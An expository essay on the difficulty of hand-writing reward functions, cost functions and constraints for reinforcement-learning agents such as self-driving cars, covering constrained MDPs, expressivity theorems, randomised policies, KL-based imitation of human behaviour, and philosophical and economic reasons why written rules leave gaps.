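# Why constraints and cost functions for AI agents are hard to design by hand

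## What it means to write a constraint or a cost function for an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries actions, a formula scores the results, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring actions more frequent. Engineers use it for robots, video-game characters and self-driving cars, among other things, because they do not have to program the behaviour line by line. They still have to write the formula, and training increases whatever the formula measures, whether or not they intended it.

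A reward function scores each step of an agent's activity, and training maximises the total. A separate cost function scores unwanted behaviour at each step. A constraint is a limit on the agent's behaviour, in formal work usually a ceiling on its expected total cost. People mostly write these functions by hand and find it hard, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because the work takes skill and labour.

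### A car that should hurry but not drive aggressively

A company may want its self-driving car to arrive quickly but never drive aggressively. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses a similar example to show that travel time is easy to define, while a cost that covers aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other unsafe manoeuvre is hard to define.

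In the standard description of such a task, the car is at each moment in a state *s*, which consists of its position and speed, the road, and the vehicles and people nearby. It takes an action *a*, such as steering, braking or accelerating, which leads to a new state. It chooses actions using a policy π, usually a neural network, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish. The reward function R(s, a) gives each step a number. Here it could be −1 for every second on the road, so that the quickest trip has the highest total.

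Traffic differs from one drive to the next, so what training tries to raise is an expected total:

J(π, R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The same expression works for a cost. If C(s, a) is 1 in any step in which the car drives aggressively and 0 otherwise, then J(π, C) is the expected amount of aggressive driving.

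A constrained Markov decision process puts the two together. With K different costs C₁ to C_K and a threshold dₖ for each, the problem is to

maximise J(π, R) over all policies π, subject to J(π, Cₖ) ≤ dₖ for every k from 1 to K.

The problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected costs all stay at or below their thresholds. A policy with an expected cost above its threshold is ruled out, however much time it saves.

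When a cost takes only the values 0 and 1, its threshold is easy to interpret. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, divide both sides of the inequality by the sum of the discount weights, which turns the threshold into the share of steps in which the behaviour may occur. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in a ten-minute drive. If discounting is negligible, a threshold of 1% allows it an average of 60 aggressive steps, or six seconds, per drive. Because this is an average, nine drives with no aggressive steps and one with a full minute of tailgating also satisfy the threshold. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can set the threshold to zero, so that the policy may never take a step that carries a cost. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a hard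 constraint.

### Why a ceiling is not a penalty

The more common way to discourage a behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σₖ wₖ Cₖ(s, a)

The designer picks each weight wₖ before training and keeps it fixed. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, illustrates what can go wrong with a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly, even after paying the fines.

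Suppose a car earns 20 dollars per trip. It completes two trips an hour if it drives carefully and three if it drives recklessly, but reckless driving causes one extra collision every ten hours. Reckless driving then earns an extra 200 dollars for each extra collision, so any fine below 200 dollars per collision produces a reckless car. If the company doubles its fares, the break-even fine rises to 400 dollars, and a fine of 300 dollars that used to work no longer does, even though nobody's view of how bad collisions are has changed.

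With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it. OpenAI describes this as designers picking outcomes instead of trade-offs. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λₖ that rises while the policy exceeds threshold k and falls while the policy stays under it. The agent still learns from a penalised reward, R − Σₖ λₖCₖ, but the algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy meets the thresholds.

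A constraint still differs from a penalty in the reward after training has found the right penalty weights, so a designer who knew those weights in advance could not simply write them into the reward. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows this with a two-state example. From the left state, the agent can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second score. A step in the right state adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts, and the constraint is that the second score must average at least zero. The agent starts on the left in two-thirds of runs and on the right in the rest. The best policy that meets the constraint moves right from the left state exactly half the time, since ⅔ × ½ × (−1) + ⅓ = 0.

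Another approach is to drop the constraint and add the second score to the reward with a fixed weight λ. Moving right is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it never moves and forgoes available reward. At exactly 1 the options tie, so the half-and-half policy scores no better than any other. The post uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed weights are enough. It argues that continually adjusting the weights during training can avoid this problem, though it cites no complete proof.

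It is less clear how much this matters for a real car. The post notes that with *n* constraints some optimal policy needs to randomise in at most *n* states, and that randomised decisions are hard to defend to anyone who asks for an explanation. The fare example is probably the better guide to practice. Neither example addresses how to define the function C, which both penalties and constraints need. A Lagrange multiplier can find the right penalty for aggressive driving only after someone has defined aggressive driving.

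### The design loop

Roy and colleagues, who worked on video-game characters, describe how an engineer designs such a function. The engineer decides what behaviour the system should show, writes a function whose best policy would produce that behaviour, trains an agent on it, and inspects the result. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer revises the function and trains again. Several rounds are normal, and each requires a full training run.

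An engineer cannot always tell from an agent's behaviour what went wrong in its design. If the car still cuts in on other drivers, the cost function may be wrong, the threshold may be too loose, or training may have missed a good policy that scored better under the cost function. Current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so a correct formula can still produce a bad driver. In practice, the engineer ends up looking for a formula that makes one particular algorithm produce a satisfactory policy.

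Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to tuning a function in response to the agent's behavior. A function tuned this way suits the algorithm, training time and test situations used, and its effects elsewhere are unknown. They accept a revision when watching the agent has changed the designer's own idea of good driving, provided that the revision only records the new idea.

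Designers make most of their decisions when they write the constraint or cost function, starting with the choice of features, the quantities that a program can compute from a state and an action. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists the features that researchers have used for driving, including collisions, distance to other vehicles, headway (the gap to the vehicle in front), time-to-collision (how long until two vehicles meet if neither changes course), hard braking, steering angle, speed above the limit, and jerk (how fast acceleration changes). Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in imperfectly for something the designer cares about, such as how aggressively the car drives. A short time-to-collision calls for an immediate response, whereas a short headway may be harmless. A penalty on hard braking makes the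 ride smoother but also discourages emergency stops. The prevailing industry standard for comfort measures vibration in the passenger's spine, which is of little use for a car that may be empty.

The designer must also choose weights. The typical driving reward is a sum of terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and researchers often set each weight by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms, and the best weights may change with the manoeuvre or the surroundings. A constraint replaces the weight with a threshold, which is hard to guess when the cost has no natural unit. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs to expect. Their own thresholds are frequencies, such as staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, which are easy to understand.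 But this approach needs a signal to count, and while a game engine can detect whether a character is standing in lava, it has no comparable signal for aggression.

A first attempt at a cost function for a car's lane changes might assign a cost of 1 if the car changes lanes while its time-to-collision with any vehicle in the new lane is below three seconds, or while its jerk exceeds some limit. This rule contains two features, two cut-off values and an "or", and it still needs a limit on the total cost. It penalizes a car that swerves to miss a child, but not one that weaves smoothly through four lanes of traffic with 3.1 seconds to spare each time.

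### Three difficulties

The lane-change rule fails because the requirement is hard to express in code. People recognise aggressive driving, but they cannot list its conditions and do not fully agree on what counts. Chirra and colleagues note that judgments of safety vary with individual preference. "Drive like a human" is even harder to encode because it specifies no feature at all. Such instructions also leave much unstated. Anwar and colleagues point out that a human driver told to "minimise travel time" will still obey traffic rules and avoid pedestrians, whereas an agent has only the formula. In their account, the "do this" part of a task is often easy to encode, but the "do not do that" part is hard.

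Changing an agent's behaviour also takes a skill that few people have. A passenger can tell that a ride is too rough, and a driving instructor could point out a risky overtake, but neither can correct the car, because that requires changing a feature or a weight and training the agent again to see the effect. Knox and colleagues report that people in the field widely regard reward design as difficult, especially for those without considerable experience. This evidence is anecdotal, so it is weak support. Experience does not make the work systematic either, since all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

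Many violations also come to light only when somebody watches the trained agent. Nine of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed have no term for comfort, so a car trained on one of them isn't penalised for lurching. The designer may not notice the omission until the car lurches. Knox and colleagues propose a check for loopholes, meaning bad behaviour that the reward encourages. The designer takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two scores. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. However, the designer can only run this check on bad behaviour that somebody has already observed or imagined.

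These difficulties do not always occur together. An expert with years of practice can still forget to account for jerk, and a fleet manager who does not program may be unable to write a speed cap that takes one line of code.

### Limits that are easy to write

Many of the most important constraints are short and can be written by hand. A car must not exceed 50 kilometres an hour on a given street, a robot arm's elbow must stay between two angles, and a vehicle must not touch anything. The program compares a measured number with a fixed one, and an inspector who has never trained an agent can read the rule and check the logs against it. Some limits need no learning. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot that shuts down whenever a person comes too close, or that works behind a barrier, but warns that such simple measures will not always be available for systems that operate under a wider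 range of conditions.

Engineers have also written down richer notions of safety, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that calculates the worst-case time-to-collision when a car follows another, moves sideways or yields. It acts as a separate layer on top of the software that plans the car's route through traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues think such models could supply the transparent definition of safety that driving rewards lack, but they knew of no reinforcement-learning system that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

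Even simple limits become less clear when written as terms in a reward. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape in a car park gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and whether that penalty is large depends on every other term in the reward. None of the driving rewards in the review strictly enforces the speed limit. They penalize speeding in proportion to the excess, so an agent can still gain by speeding if the other terms outweigh the penalty. This is a reason to keep such limits as constraints with their own thresholds, which can still be written by hand.

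### Impossible to express, or too hard to write

The more general reply to pessimism is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that any goal can be treated as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. If that is right, a reward function for "drive without aggression" exists, and a designer who fails to write it has not found it yet. The hypothesis has let researchers build theory and algorithms for one kind of problem, but it is open to dispute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for it to hold, and the two-state example above is hard to reconcile with a strict reading.

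The statement that a requirement "cannot be written as a formula" can mean two things. The first is that no formula of the permitted kind exists. This is a mathematical claim, which a proof or a counterexample can settle. For example, no fixed weight singles out the half-and-half policy. The second is that a formula exists but nobody can produce it. Aggressive driving seems to be an example. Suppose a panel of experienced drivers marked every combination of state and action as aggressive or not. If the state recorded enough of the recent past, the resulting table would work as a cost function. But if twenty quantities describe each combination and each takes only ten values, the table has 10²⁰ rows, far too many for a panel to mark.

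Roy and colleagues make the same point about rewards. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward function may not be simple, and some behaviours may need one that lies "beyond the reach of human intuition". So the hypothesis can be true even if an engineer is right that coding "aggressive" is impractical. The difficulty comes from limits on people, tools and time, and it could ease with better ways of producing the table, such as learning it from the drivers' judgments of a small sample of its rows.

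## What theory says a formula can and cannot express

For several large families of requirements, researchers have worked out whether a permitted type of formula can express them. That type is usually a Markov reward function, which most reinforcement learning uses. It scores each step from the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, and ignores everything earlier. Markov reward functions cannot express some ordinary requirements, including "behave like a human" taken literally.

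### Tasks that no step-by-step reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward signal that conveys it to the agent, which reward design usually treats as one. The task can take three forms. A designer may name a set of acceptable policies and reject all others. She may rank policies, say as good, tolerable and dangerous, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she may rank trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her prefer a slow, safe arrival to a fast, risky one. A reward function expresses the task if ordering the policies or trajectories by total reward matches her order. For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function does this.

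One of their examples has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that shuttles between two doorways and passes through each on the left or the right. The designer accepts left at the first doorway and right at the second, or the reverse, but not the same side at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the total reward over a run from always passing left or right at the first doorway, and L₂ and R₂ the totals at the second. The acceptable policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

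The requirement concerns how two choices relate, but a Markov reward scores each choice separately. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable as long as the agent keeps to it. Conventions among people often have this form. For example, a pedestrian wants an oncoming robot to pick a side and stay there, but may not care which side.

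Abel and colleagues also tried to estimate how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually one with four states and three actions and therefore 81 deterministic policies. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike. This is evidence that the failures are not confined to contrived cases, but it doesn't show how often they occur in the tasks engineers care about, because those tasks aren't drawn at random.

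The same paper gives an algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each one visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a system of linear conditions that require the acceptable policies to score equally and these neighbouring policies to score less. The rewards must be allowed to take any real value. If they are restricted to a finite list of values, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

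The algorithm is of limited help to a designer because it needs the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment as input, and a designer who cannot define aggressive driving cannot supply either in the detail required. A reward that is correct in one environment also may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a correct reward function in each of several environments even when no single function works in all of them.

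### What the designer's preferences have to be like

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. A history, in their account, is a record of everything observed and done, and the designer can compare histories and also gambles between them. They prove that a Markov reward reproduces her preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for rational choice in the 1940s:

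- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap between them by a discount factor that depends on the step, but may not reverse their order. The doorway task breaks this axiom because the correct choice at the second doorway depends on what the robot did at the first.

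Any of the axioms can fail for a sensible designer. Some people hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, have no common measure, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals of this kind. Constraints conflict with the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small abstract environment, but the same conflict can arise with a car. Suppose a company limits aggressive driving to 1% of steps on average. A calm style is aggressive in 0.5% of steps and a faster, brisk style in 1.5%, so the company prefers calm because brisk breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip before each drive decides whether the car uses the chosen style or crawls along with no aggressive steps. If every drive counts equally, brisk-or-crawl averages 0.75%, which is within the limit, and it is faster than calm-or-crawl, so the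 company now prefers brisk. Under independence, the preference should not have changed, because the crawl was the same in both gambles.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for problems with several rewards. A single reward function can rank all policies exactly as a rule for combining those rewards does only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. Constraints do not meet this condition, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy satisfies the constraint. Putting safety first and using speed only to break ties does not meet it either, and neither does judging a policy by its worst score.

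Skalse and Abate prove similar results for attitudes to risk. A designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second averages 5.5. An economist would model this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a total equal to a curved function of another reward's total on every possible trajectory, provided that the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. A new Markov reward can only rescale the original total and add a constant to it.

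Their third family is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "You should always be able to return to the start." A road-safety engineer might want something closer to "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is close." In any one known environment, a reward function for such a task exists, because someone could list the states from which return is possible. But no single function works in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. Listing the states by hand also defeats much of the purpose of letting an agent learn in an unmapped environment.

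How damaging these theorems are depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy and the reward must therefore also distinguish between mediocre ones. Rewards can express many more tasks if the right policy only has to rank first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that any policy that takes one fixed action in each state is optimal under a trivial reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, so the designer must already have the policy.

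A task that no Markov reward can express may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for many of the problems they discuss, including Lagrangian methods for constraints. The theorems show that adjusting an ordinary reward more carefully cannot solve these problems.

### Why a constraint can call for random choices

The best policy in the earlier two-state example had to randomise, and the same can happen with the calm and brisk styles. A car that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin averages exactly 1% and is faster than one that always drives calmly.

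Without a constraint, choosing at random between two policies doesn't help, because the mixture's expected reward is an average of theirs and never exceeds the larger. Some deterministic policy is therefore always among the best. With two quantities to track, each policy is a point on a plane, with speed on one axis and aggression on the other. The achievable points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies, and an ordinary reward always has an optimum at a corner. A limit on aggression cuts off part of the polygon, and the best remaining point often lies where the limit crosses an edge. That point is a random mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of the edge.

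Many engineers would rather not use an optimal policy that acts at random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most of the popular kinds of constraint, although the paper provides polynomial-time algorithms that come close to it. The need for randomness may be weaker in physical systems than in small examples. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), deterministic policies suffice under a certain assumption when states and actions are continuous. Roughly, a car on a real road almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it can drive briskly in some of many nearly identical states and calmly in others, with small differences in position replacing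 the random choice.

### "Behave like a human" describes a pattern of choices

For most constraints, randomness is a side effect, but when an agent is required to behave like a human, variation can be part of what the designer wants. Suppose that at a junction where neither road is better, people go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. Either turn is human-like, so an agent that always goes left makes a human-like choice each time, but its behaviour over a hundred occasions does not resemble people's. The resemblance depends on the distribution of choices and cannot be judged from a single step.

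A reward on the two turns cannot produce this distribution. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left, and let r_L and r_R be the rewards for left and right. The expected reward is

p·r_L + (1 − p)·r_R = r_R + p·(r_L − r_R).

This is a straight line in p, so the best p is 1 if left gives more reward and 0 if right does. If they give the same reward, every p is equally good, and a 70:30 split does only as well as always going left, always going right or flipping a fair coin. The same holds in a longer task, where r_L and r_R stand for the best total reward that can follow each turn. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a policy is optimal under a Markov reward exactly when it chooses only among the best actions in each state, however it chooses among them. In their example, a player should choose rock, paper and scissors equally often, but no Markov reward makes that the only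 optimal policy.

Constraints do better because they can require the agent to go left exactly 70% of the time. Suppose going left has a cost of 1 with a threshold of 0.7, and going right has a cost of 1 with a threshold of 0.3. If p is the probability of going left, the agent must satisfy p ≤ 0.7 and 1 − p ≤ 0.3, and only p = 0.7 satisfies both. But the designer could set these thresholds only because somebody had already watched the junction and counted the 70%.

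Each further situation needs at least one more number. A thousand situations with five options each need 4,000 numbers, because the last frequency in each situation follows from the other four. The costs also become more awkward, since the agent reaches some situations more often than others. A cost of 0.3 for left and −0.7 for right, with a threshold of zero, limits the share of lefts to at most 70% however often the agent reaches the junction. A second cost with the signs reversed keeps the share from falling below 70%. Even then, an agent that never reaches the junction satisfies both limits. Making it visit the places that people visit would take still more numbers.

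A designer with a statistical model of human choices might try to use it as the reward. Let h(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, here 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and reward each action with ln h(a), so that common actions score higher than rare ones. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected reward is p·ln 0.7 + (1 − p)·ln 0.3, or about −0.357p − 1.204(1 − p). This is again a straight line, with its maximum at p = 1. Matching the human frequencies scores −0.611 and always going left scores −0.357, so the agent learns to take the most typical action every time.

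What is missing is a reason to vary. Entropy supplies one. It measures how unpredictable a policy is, and its formula is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and largest for one that chooses evenly. Added to the expected log-probability, it gives

Σ π(a) ln h(a) − Σ π(a) ln π(a) = −Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/h(a)] = −KL(π‖h).

The last quantity is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the sum has exactly one maximum, at π = h, which is 70:30 at this junction.

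| Share of left turns | Expected log-probability | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.441 | 0.325 | −0.116 |
| 100% | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

This does not contradict the theorems, because entropy is not a Markov reward. Its contribution to a step, −ln π(a), depends on the agent's probability of taking the action, so the same turn at the same junction scores differently for different policies. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of such goals, which depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The class includes constrained problems and learning from a demonstrator, and the paper shows that stationary reward functions cannot express it.

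Developers of language models use the same identity. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that training a language model on reward alone narrows its output to whatever scores highest. The usual remedy is to penalize divergence from the original model. Korbak and Perez argue that this penalty splits the work into defining the distribution the model should have and getting the model close to it.

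The same split applies at the junction. A programmer can write the divergence in one line, and the same line works for junctions, staircases and conversations. But it contains h, and the value of h at a particular junction can't be worked out from the formula. The programmer has to get it by observing people, either directly, as a table of frequencies or a model fitted to recordings, or indirectly, through a discriminator that learns to tell human behaviour from the agent's. So "behave like a human" is hard to write by hand mainly because it depends on data about what people do.

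### Which human, and how much likeness

The argument so far relies on there being one human distribution to match. But the 70:30 split could arise because each person varies from day to day, or because 70% of people always go left and the other 30% always go right. In the second case, each person makes the same turn on all ten visits, whereas an agent that chooses afresh each time does so in only about 2.8% of ten-visit runs (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). The agent matches the population's overall frequencies without behaving like anyone in it. To imitate one person, it would have to pick a side and keep to it, which is the kind of task that Abel and colleagues proved inexpressible.

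The company also has to choose whose behaviour to record. A log of ordinary traffic includes speeding and tailgating, and an agent that matches it will speed and tailgate at the usual rates. Bowling and colleagues answer a related objection, that people often violate the axioms of rational choice, by distinguishing a person's goals from the behaviour used to pursue them. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help when the behaviour is itself the goal. No divergence formula determines whether the agent should match typical drivers, careful ones, or typical drivers minus their faults, so the company has to decide, and in the last case someone must also say which habits are faults.

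A stronger objection is that few applications need the whole distribution. A passenger wants the car to do nothing that a person would find bizarre, and always going left at the junction is not bizarre. A cost for each step can express this weaker requirement. The cost is 1 if the human model gives the chosen action a probability below, say, 1%, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary constrained methods can enforce this requirement without making the car choose at random, and always going left satisfies it. The full distribution matters when somebody sees many choices side by side, as in a simulated city where traffic should spread over the roads as real traffic does, or a game where players would soon learn to predict an opponent that never varies. The owner of a single delivery robot probably wants only the weaker requirement. Enforcing it still takes the human model h, but h only has to be accurate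 enough to tell rare actions from common ones.

Between the extremes, the designer can trade off likeness against some other goal. If the agent maximises a task reward r minus β times the divergence, its best policy is proportional to h(a)·exp(r(a)/β). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives this for β = 1, with the original language model in place of h. Suppose that the right-hand road saves time worth 1 unit of reward. The agent then goes left 46% of the time with β = 1 and 68% of the time with β = 10. Because β sets the degree of likeness, the designer must again choose a weight, in units that few people understand intuitively.

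### Giving the agent a memory

Many of the impossibility results depend on what the state contains. If the doorway robot's state includes which side it took last time, a reward of 1 for switching sides solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the example in general. They also note that if the reward may depend on the whole history, the four older axioms are enough without the fifth. Such a reward may need a complete memory of the past, which a real agent may not be able to store or compute. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them may be hopeless.

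There are more compact ways to add memory. A reward machine adds a small diagram of stages to the reward to track how far a task has progressed, and temporal logic sets conditions on a whole run, such as that something must "eventually" or "never" happen. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both can express a two-state task like that of the doorways. Regularised reinforcement learning, the family that includes the entropy term, cannot, so the term that solves the junction does not solve the doorways. Temporal logic, however, cannot express some policy rankings that a plain Markov reward captures easily.

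Under a constraint, it helps the agent to remember how much of its allowance it has used. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add the Lagrange multipliers to the state and keep updating them while the agent acts. When the car has been driven too briskly, the multiplier rises and the policy produces calmer driving. When there is slack, the driving becomes brisk again. They prove that the resulting actions follow the optimal policy, even where no fixed combination of rewards would produce it. A stricter method, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes to Sootla and colleagues, sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance has run out. It aims to keep the limit on practically every run, not just on average, so nine calm drives could no longer make up for one with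 a full minute of tailgating.

An agent with such a memory must keep it up to date. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that if the state includes the rewards collected so far, the agent still needs the reward signal, or a learned model of it, after training has ended. This is easy to provide when the signal is a speedometer reading, but harder when it came from a panel of people who watched the training runs and are no longer available.

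A richer state also removes the mathematical obstacle at the junction. Suppose the state includes a fresh random number u between 0 and 1 on every visit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for going left when u is below 0.7 and for going right otherwise. This is an ordinary Markov reward on the enlarged state, and its only optimal policy is deterministic and sends the agent left on 70% of its visits. However, the designer still has to write 0.7 into the reward, and another junction would need a different number. If each person always goes the same way, the designer can draw u once per agent instead of once per visit, but she can only know this by following the same people over several visits.

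## Why theory expects written prohibitions to leave gaps

The expressivity theorems apply even to a designer who knows exactly what she wants. Most designers also leave things out. The lane-change rule penalised a car for swerving to miss a child. An engineer could add an exception for that, but early AI research, philosophy and economics each give a reason to expect that something else would still be missing.

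### A list with no natural end

Some early AI researchers wanted programs to work out what to do by logical deduction from sentences about the world. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) describes an obstacle to this plan, called the qualification problem. A programmer would have to list an implausible number of conditions to state fully when an action will succeed. For example, a rowboat will get someone across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further conditions, and each one makes the rule harder to apply.

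McCarthy imagines an "inventive dunce" who hears the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals crossing a river in a boat for two. The dunce suggests using a bridge upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the person posing the puzzle excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

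A prohibition can be incomplete in two ways. First, it needs exceptions, and these have exceptions of their own. For example, a car may have to break a rule to avoid a child, but it should not swerve into a cyclist to do so. Second, the rule leaves out some harmful manoeuvres. Training can lead to these because it reinforces whatever scores well, including options that nobody thought to exclude.

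McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If nothing in the facts implies that the oars are missing, the program infers that the boat will work, and it withdraws that conclusion if a leak is later added to the facts. The conclusion can be wrong if the list of facts is incomplete. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant, but McCarthy thought that a person standing by a real river should treat it as a hypothesis. A hand-written cost function builds in a similar assumption because it assigns zero cost to whatever it omits, and an ordinary agent has no way to treat that zero as provisional.

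In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987), Ginsberg and Smith saw serious difficulties in the earlier formal solutions and proposed linking each action to a set of constraints that could block it. This may organise the reasoning better, but someone still has to supply the constraints.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle, which is that people may be unable to state even the conditions they already use. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and some hold a completely wrong theory of it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) extends the point to recognising things. People know a friend's face at a glance, but almost any description they give would fit millions of others. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 facial features, but the picture still served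 only as one clue among several.

Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on details while attending to the whole they make up. A passenger who finds a ride aggressive is attending to the ride as a whole, and may not know whether she is reacting to the gap to the car ahead, sudden changes in acceleration, or the way other drivers brake. If an engineer asks her for a rule, she may give a wrong one. In experiments that Polanyi cites, people learned to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. An engineer who interviews expert drivers could therefore end up with features the experts don't use.

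Polanyi allows that the details may be discoverable. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and people could easily notice the shock syllables once someone had identified them. So his argument is a much stronger objection to writing a rule by introspection than to fitting one to recordings. He adds that teaching by example leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort. An engineer who replaces a written rule with demonstrations relies on the training algorithm to bridge that gap, which it may do differently from a human pupil.

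### Omissions that make economic sense

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Economists' ideal contract would set the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts fall far short of this. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

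Some of the reasons are familiar from McCarthy and Polanyi. People don't foresee every situation and can't describe every one unambiguously. Another reason, from economics, is that a clause can cost more to write than it saves. If it takes an engineer a week to write and test, and would prevent one scraped bumper a year, omitting it may be the right decision. A designer may also leave a gap on purpose because she expects to know more later. Each omission can be sensible and the function will still have many gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

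They also draw on economic research on jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving, and paying mechanics per repair encourages them to invent faults. The employer may do better by weakening the incentive for the tasks she can measure well. Likewise, a designer who can measure a car's speed but not its courtesy to other drivers may get better driving by rewarding speed less.

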